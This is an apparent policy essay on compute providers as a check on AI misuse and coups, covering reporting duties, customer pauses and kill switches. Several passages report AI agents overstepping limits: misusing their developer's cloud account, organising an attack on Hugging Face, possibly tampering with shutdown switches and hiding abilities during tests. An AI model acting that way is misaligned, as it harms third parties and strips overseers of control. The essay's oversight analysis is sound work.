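Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable ones with several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one secret loyalty can't compromise every system.

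A compute provider could also refuse to cooperate, since an AI workforce needs data centres and the people running them could shut the workforce down. But a few executives are a poor substitute for thousands of soldiers and civil servants, because a plotter would have far fewer people to persuade, threaten or replace.

Using more providers would not necessarily make refusal more effective. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three, and each has an 80 percent chance of cooperating with an unlawful order, independently of the others. If the plotter needs all three, the chance that all will cooperate is about 51 percent. If any one has enough chips to do the job, the chance that at least one will cooperate is more than 99 percent. Spreading AI across providers therefore creates a veto only if no provider is sufficient alone. Having several suppliers can still help by leaving courts, legislators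 and opposition parties with capable AI systems of their own.

### Could a provider refuse its own government?

The US government is a major customer of the largest cloud companies, but it may have less leverage over them than its spending suggests. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion over more than five years. Microsoft alone now receives more than $9 billion from OpenAI in three months. However, the intelligence agencies have other contracts, some of them secret, and smaller providers may depend much more on government work.

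Export licences probably give the government more leverage over data centres abroad, because a company needs to buy chips to grow. The Pentagon could also label a provider a supply-chain risk, as it did Anthropic, if the provider withdrew service from the military.

The government may not need a private provider. If it runs a model in a data centre that it owns and staffs, no outside company can refuse its requests. Its El Capitan supercomputer in California, which it uses mainly for nuclear weapons research, has more than 44,000 AMD processors designed for AI and scientific work. That is far fewer than the largest commercial clusters have, but enough to run many copies of a trained model.

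A president could also try to take over private data centres. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Within eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to do it, and the government returned the mills. This precedent is encouraging for a company with a good legal case, but somebody attempting a coup might not accept the ruling as Truman did, and eight weeks could be far too long to wait for one.

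Even a provider willing to refuse might not know when to do so. It could not tell from usage data whether AI agents were planning arrests of opposition leaders or processing tax returns. Government work often runs in isolated data centres where few employees have clearance to know its purpose, and those who do may be breaking the law if they tell anyone else.

### The case against corporate refusal

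Many people would not want a provider to have the power to cut off a government's computing. Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislators can restrain it between elections, but a cloud company's directors answer to shareholders. If Amazon could decide which military operations deserved computing power, it would be making defence policy without having been elected. A hostile country might also benefit if a supplier withdrew during a war.

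The argument about coups partly supports this objection, because Davidson and colleagues count the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt one. Several of the largest compute providers are also AI developers, so giving them a veto over the government would weaken possible plotters in government but strengthen possible plotters at AI companies.

But a provider can sometimes refuse to take part without overruling the government. A provider that contests an order in court and accepts the ruling, as Truman's steel companies and Yahoo did, leaves the decision with public institutions. A provider can also turn down a contract it finds objectionable, as long as the government can hire another company. This argument gets weaker as the number of capable providers falls, because if only one company were suitable, its refusal would decide the outcome.

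It is much harder to justify a provider defying a valid law or a final court ruling because it thinks the policy is wrong. Some laws are unjust, and an employee may have good moral reasons to resign rather than carry them out. But a company that claimed a general right to disobey would ask the public to trust its judgement where it has money at stake, and the same right would protect a company that ignored safety laws.

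Any of this would be hard to apply during a coup, because people would disagree about who the government was. Suppose a president loses an election, refuses to leave and orders a provider to keep running the AI agents that manage the security services, while the winner orders it to stop. The provider could not stay neutral by doing nothing, since the agents would keep working for whoever controlled the accounts. It could follow the courts if they ruled in time, but otherwise a few executives would have to decide which president to obey.

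## Which rules would make the check reliable?

A law could spare executives many of these decisions by specifying in advance what a provider must report, who may ask for more, and who can order the provider to cut off a customer. American law on child sexual abuse material is one working model. It requires companies to report the material they find but does not require them to search for it.

### How companies report child abuse

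A 2008 law requires online companies to report any apparent child sexual abuse material they learn of on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit that Congress set up in 1984. NCMEC makes the reports available to the police. Under the U.S. Code, a large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for the first failure and up to $1 million for each later one. The same section does not require companies to monitor their customers.

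Many large companies search anyway. They mostly use hashing, which turns each file into a short code that software can compare with the codes of known images. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12 million of these codes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all from companies, and escalated about one in 400 to the police as urgent. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but only a little over 300 sent any reports that year, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the reports. Company size explains much of this, but a company that doesn't search will also find less to report.

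Many reports are of little use. More than 10 percent of company reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to locate the offence. Amazon's AI division sent over 1.1 million reports about suspected material in AI training data, none of which contained information about an offender or victim that the police could act on. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to technology companies about poor reports. The Washington Times (2026) noted that false positives waste investigators' time.

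Widening the duty can also quickly increase the number of reports. In 2024 Congress extended it to the online enticement and sex trafficking of children. Trafficking reports rose from 5,976 in the first half of that year to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*. NCMEC considers the new figure more realistic, but it also means reading about ten times as many reports.

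### Why the law does not make companies search

The Fourth Amendment restricts only searches by the government and anyone acting for it, so prosecutors can use what a company finds when it scans its own servers for its own reasons. But when a law compels a private company to search, the company "acts as an agent of the government", according to an appeals court ruling quoted by Stanford CIS (2020). The search would then usually need a warrant, and without one a judge could exclude the evidence from a trial.

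Strong encouragement can have the same effect. Federal rules once allowed, but did not require, railways to give their workers certain drug tests. The rules also overrode conflicting state laws and private agreements, and entitled the regulator to some of the results. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to these tests. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (2022) warns that new incentives to scan for abuse material could turn online companies into government agents in the same way.

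The duty to report has survived challenges so far. An appeals court held that a reporting requirement alone did not make AOL a government agent. Wisconsin's Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about Google, in an opinion published by FindLaw.

The law is less settled on what officials may do with a report. In Justia's *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), an appeals court decided that NCMEC was part of the government when it opened email attachments that AOL had forwarded. Another appeals court has since agreed, according to Mondaq's *Second Circuit clarifies that independent actions taken by ECSPs to rout out*. Appeals courts disagree about whether the police need a warrant to open a file that software has matched but no employee has viewed.

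A compute law could avoid most of these problems by relying on billing records. A provider has to count a customer's chip-hours to charge for them, so it knows the total without searching for anything. A law that made providers scan customers' code would be much easier to challenge. A duty to classify workloads from power and memory readings falls in between, because a court might decide that customers have no right to privacy in those readings. A regulator that mainly wants to halt a training run would care less about losing evidence at a trial, but a customer could also ask a court to stop the searches.

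The child-abuse model works less well when a company has to judge what something means. In *Digital Dog Sniffers*, Park (2025) examines the Cooper Davis Act, a bill that would have made online companies report certain drug crimes directly to the Drug Enforcement Administration. The bill did not require searches, but it prohibited companies from deliberately blinding themselves to violations. Park argues that this would have pushed them towards large automated searches for a crime that depends heavily on context. The bill expired in January 2025.

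A customer either has or hasn't used a given number of chip-hours, but "suspicious AI project" is a vague category. Deciding what belongs in it is like classifying a message about pills, which may be a sale, a joke or a question about a prescription.

### Eight rules and their costs

The table lists rules that legislators could combine.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only above a fixed amount of compute | Excessive or arbitrary reporting | Misses small projects and needs regular updates |
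| A judge's approval for detailed records | Officials searching through a customer's work without good reason | Delay |
| A compliance unit separate from sales | Leniency towards valuable customers | More staff, who still work for the provider |
| Penalties for silence and protection for honest reports | Fear of losing a customer or being sued | Large fines encourage unnecessary reports |
| Published statistics | Secret cooperation or neglect | Can reveal who the customers are |
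| Audits of providers | False or missing reports | More people with access to sensitive records |
| Notice and appeal for customers | Mistaken or self-interested cut-offs | Can warn a guilty customer |
| Equal duties for developers with their own data centres | Developers avoiding oversight by building instead of renting | The government has to inspect the sites itself |

The routine report could be a single page with the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would give law-abiding customers more privacy, but it would let a company decide whether to report a customer that may pay it billions. Automatic reports above a threshold seem safer, with a judge deciding whether officials can see more. In an emergency, officials could begin before applying to the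 judge, as long as they applied within seven days, as the USA FREEDOM Act allowed for call records.

Some decisions would still require judgement, such as whether two customers are really the same company. A compliance unit should make these decisions without asking the sales staff. Its head could answer to the board and receive pay that doesn't depend on cloud revenue. Whenever the unit decides not to report, it could record its reasons for an auditor to read. A chief executive could still cut the unit's budget.

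Fines as small as those in the child-abuse law would hardly matter to a hyperscaler. Microsoft took in $1 million from OpenAI roughly every 13 minutes between July and September 2026. Fines would have to rise with the provider's revenue to make failing to report expensive. Heavy penalties have led banks to report too much, but that is less likely where the duty to report depends on a number.

A provider also needs protection from lawsuits when it makes an honest report or obeys a valid order to pause a customer. Legislators should limit that protection to disclosures that follow the law's procedure. If it also covered informal favours to officials, as Congress's 2008 immunity for telephone companies did, the provider's lawyers would lose one of their best reasons for refusing such requests.

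Publicity can improve reporting. NCMEC names companies whose reports mostly lack the information needed to locate an offence, and three of the 12 on its latest list, including Amazon's AI division, improved significantly in early 2026. NCMEC also complains to companies privately, and those complaints may have contributed more to the improvement than the publicity did. A compute provider could publish the number of reports it filed, government requests it refused and customers it suspended. But if it has only two customers above the threshold, even a count of one could reveal a secret, so it might have to delay publication or combine its figures with other providers'.

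Auditors could check a provider's reports against a registry of chip sales, which Heim and colleagues recommend along with spot checks. Suppose the registry lists 100,000 chips at a provider whose records account for 70,000. The other 30,000 might be broken, idle or in use by a customer the provider hasn't reported, and an inspector could visit to find out.

Developers that run their own data centres would need more of these inspections, because no outside company keeps separate billing records. Heim and colleagues also propose a whistleblower scheme and limits on the partnerships that give a provider and a developer the most reason to collude.

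### Pausing a customer fairly

For Larch, the developer that is suing the Defense Department, a pause with a right of appeal could work like this:

1. The regulator sends the provider and Larch a written order that names the law Larch has allegedly broken and the chips it is using to do so.
2. The provider pauses those chips but keeps Larch's data and its partly trained model safe.
3. Larch can reply at once, and an independent engineer examines any technical dispute.
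4. The pause ends after seven days unless the regulator persuades a judge to extend it.
5. If the order turns out to be unjustified, the government pays for the lost computing time.

If a chip-hour costs $3, a week's pause would waste about $10 million of computing. That is a lot for Larch but not much for a government that really believes it is preventing a disaster. Under these rules, the June 2026 controls on Fable 5 would have gone before a judge in the first week.

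A provider that suspends an AI developer under its own terms of service should also have to give reasons, particularly if the provider sells a competing model. The main risk of advance notice is that a guilty developer will copy its model before the pause begins, so in urgent cases the notice and the pause should come at the same time.

### What can a cut-off stop?

A cut-off works best on a large training run. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so they may lose only a few hours of work in a pause, and few other companies have enough spare chips to continue the run. But if the provider lets the developer take its saved copy, the developer can resume training wherever it finds the chips. Heim and colleagues also suggest milder measures, such as slowing a customer's work or reducing the number of chips it can use.

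Stopping a model that is already in use does more collateral damage. A hospital or software company may have built services on the model, and an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's records could leave those records in a mess. The provider may also be unable to stop just one model. Amazon could withdraw Fable 5 alone because it sold the model through its own catalogue. When a developer instead runs its own software on rented chips, the provider can easily shut down the account but, according to Heim and colleagues, can't single out one model without seeing the customer's code or data.

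Once somebody has copied the weights, a cut-off may achieve little. Suppose Larch's finished model has a trillion weights of one byte each, so the file is one terabyte. An ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it in about 13 minutes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the copy would fit on two standard machines with eight chips each. Serving many users would take more machines, but a thief might not want to do that.

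A provider can slow the copying of a model's weights by limiting how fast data leaves the cluster. At 100 megabits a second, copying one terabyte would take about 22 hours. The limit would inconvenience customers with good reasons to move large files, and it would do nothing about a model whose developer had already published the weights.

### OpenAI's 35-second switch

Developers can stop their own models faster and more selectively than cloud providers can. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the models running across the company's research computers and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes other safeguards, including isolated test environments and monitoring.

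By comparison, Amazon gave notice that it was revoking access about four hours after the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5. Much of that time was presumably spent deciding what to do, and OpenAI's 35 seconds don't include that step. A faster switch would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's staff had looked into an early alert and let the tests continue.

The system covers inference, including during reinforcement learning, but apparently not pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from text without producing answers. A provider could stop both inference and pretraining by shutting down the machines.

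A provider's switch would also be harder for AI agents to reach, because it is outside the developer's systems. OpenAI's agents have already misused the company's own cloud account, so future agents might tamper with a switch that the developer controls. A regulator could require both switches and test them in regular drills.

The bigger weakness is that OpenAI decides when to use its system. Its safety policy commits it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches a critical level of risk until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The commitment is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act requires frontier developers to have such a policy, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

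In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, TechSpot reported. No cloud provider is known to have done as much about a frontier training run. But OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked another company, and OpenAI decided how long the pause would last.

### Where do providers add something?

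Regulators could put the same effort into other points of control.

| Point of control | What it can show | Can it stop the work? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Nearly everything about the model and its tests | Yes, selectively | Judges its own work |
| Evaluators inside the laboratory | Test results, agents' records, staff accounts | Not usually | Need the developer's cooperation |
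| The compute provider | Customers, chips and hours | Yes, but crudely | Commercial ties and little view of the purpose |
| Devices built into chips | Amount and perhaps type of computing | Possibly | Not ready for this use |
| Public inspectors | Whatever the law lets them examine | Yes, with legal authority | Need skilled staff and can abuse their power |

Developers already have reporting duties in California and the European Union. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit both sets of rules. Making a cloud provider collect the same safety-test results would add paperwork and another place they could leak from. The provider's bills are more useful because they can reveal a large project that a developer left out of its reports, or a developer that has never reported at all.

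Outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory can answer questions that a provider can't, such as whether a model hides its abilities during tests. METR read the records of OpenAI's agents, rather than measuring chips, to learn how they had organised the attack on Hugging Face. But an evaluator may see only the projects the laboratory shows it. A provider could give the evaluator a list of every cluster the laboratory rents, and the evaluator could ask what each one is for.

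Devices in the chips might eventually replace some of the provider's work, especially in data centres that developers own. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that experts disagree widely about how hard it would be to build a system that rival governments could trust. Optimists think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists think it is impossible. The report also describes simpler equipment that could be added to existing data centres, such as tamper-detecting power meters. Until some such technology works, a provider's bills are cheaper evidence.

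Public inspectors have no cloud sales to protect and can enter a data centre whether or not its owner rents it out, so they would be the best people to handle serious suspicions. They can't watch every customer all the time, but providers could tell them where to look. Because inspectors work for the government, their checks need court approval and appeals just as much as a provider's do.

Heim and colleagues suggest withholding chips until a developer has given notice of a large training run, which would fit well with these other controls. In the UN board's version, the notice could go to an international body instead of the developer's government. The provider would only have to check a document, as an airline checks a passport, not decide whether the model was dangerous.

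### Customers who go elsewhere

A developer that fails this check can try another provider. Within one country, the regulator could tell every large provider about a suspension, so that a customer cut off by Microsoft could not move its training run to Oracle. These notices would work as a blacklist, and a mistaken one could shut a company out of the whole market, so the customer would need a quick appeal.

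Moving abroad is harder to prevent. A frontier developer would struggle to find tens of thousands of spare chips in a country with lenient rules, but a smaller one could move much more easily. The UN board notes that renting foreign data centres could also defeat checks that depend on a chip's location or shipping records.

Heim and colleagues suggest an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering. Countries follow those standards partly because they want access to the American banking system. The United States and its allies could similarly sell advanced chips only to countries whose providers carry out the agreed checks. This would work only while the allies kept their lead in making chips, and American chip companies would lose some sales.

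Foreign customers would also have to trust the system with their secrets. Heim and colleagues point out that China's intelligence law requires Chinese companies to help the state, and that the US government used its surveillance powers in 2022 to demand data from more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They propose that American providers report a customer in an allied country to that country's government.

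They also expect some countries to resist common rules, much as Ireland used low taxes to attract multinational companies. Most governments lose something to money laundering, so they have a reason to cooperate against it. But a country that doubts the dangers of AI may see only the investment that a lenient data-centre law would bring, and most of the harm from a disaster could fall on people elsewhere.
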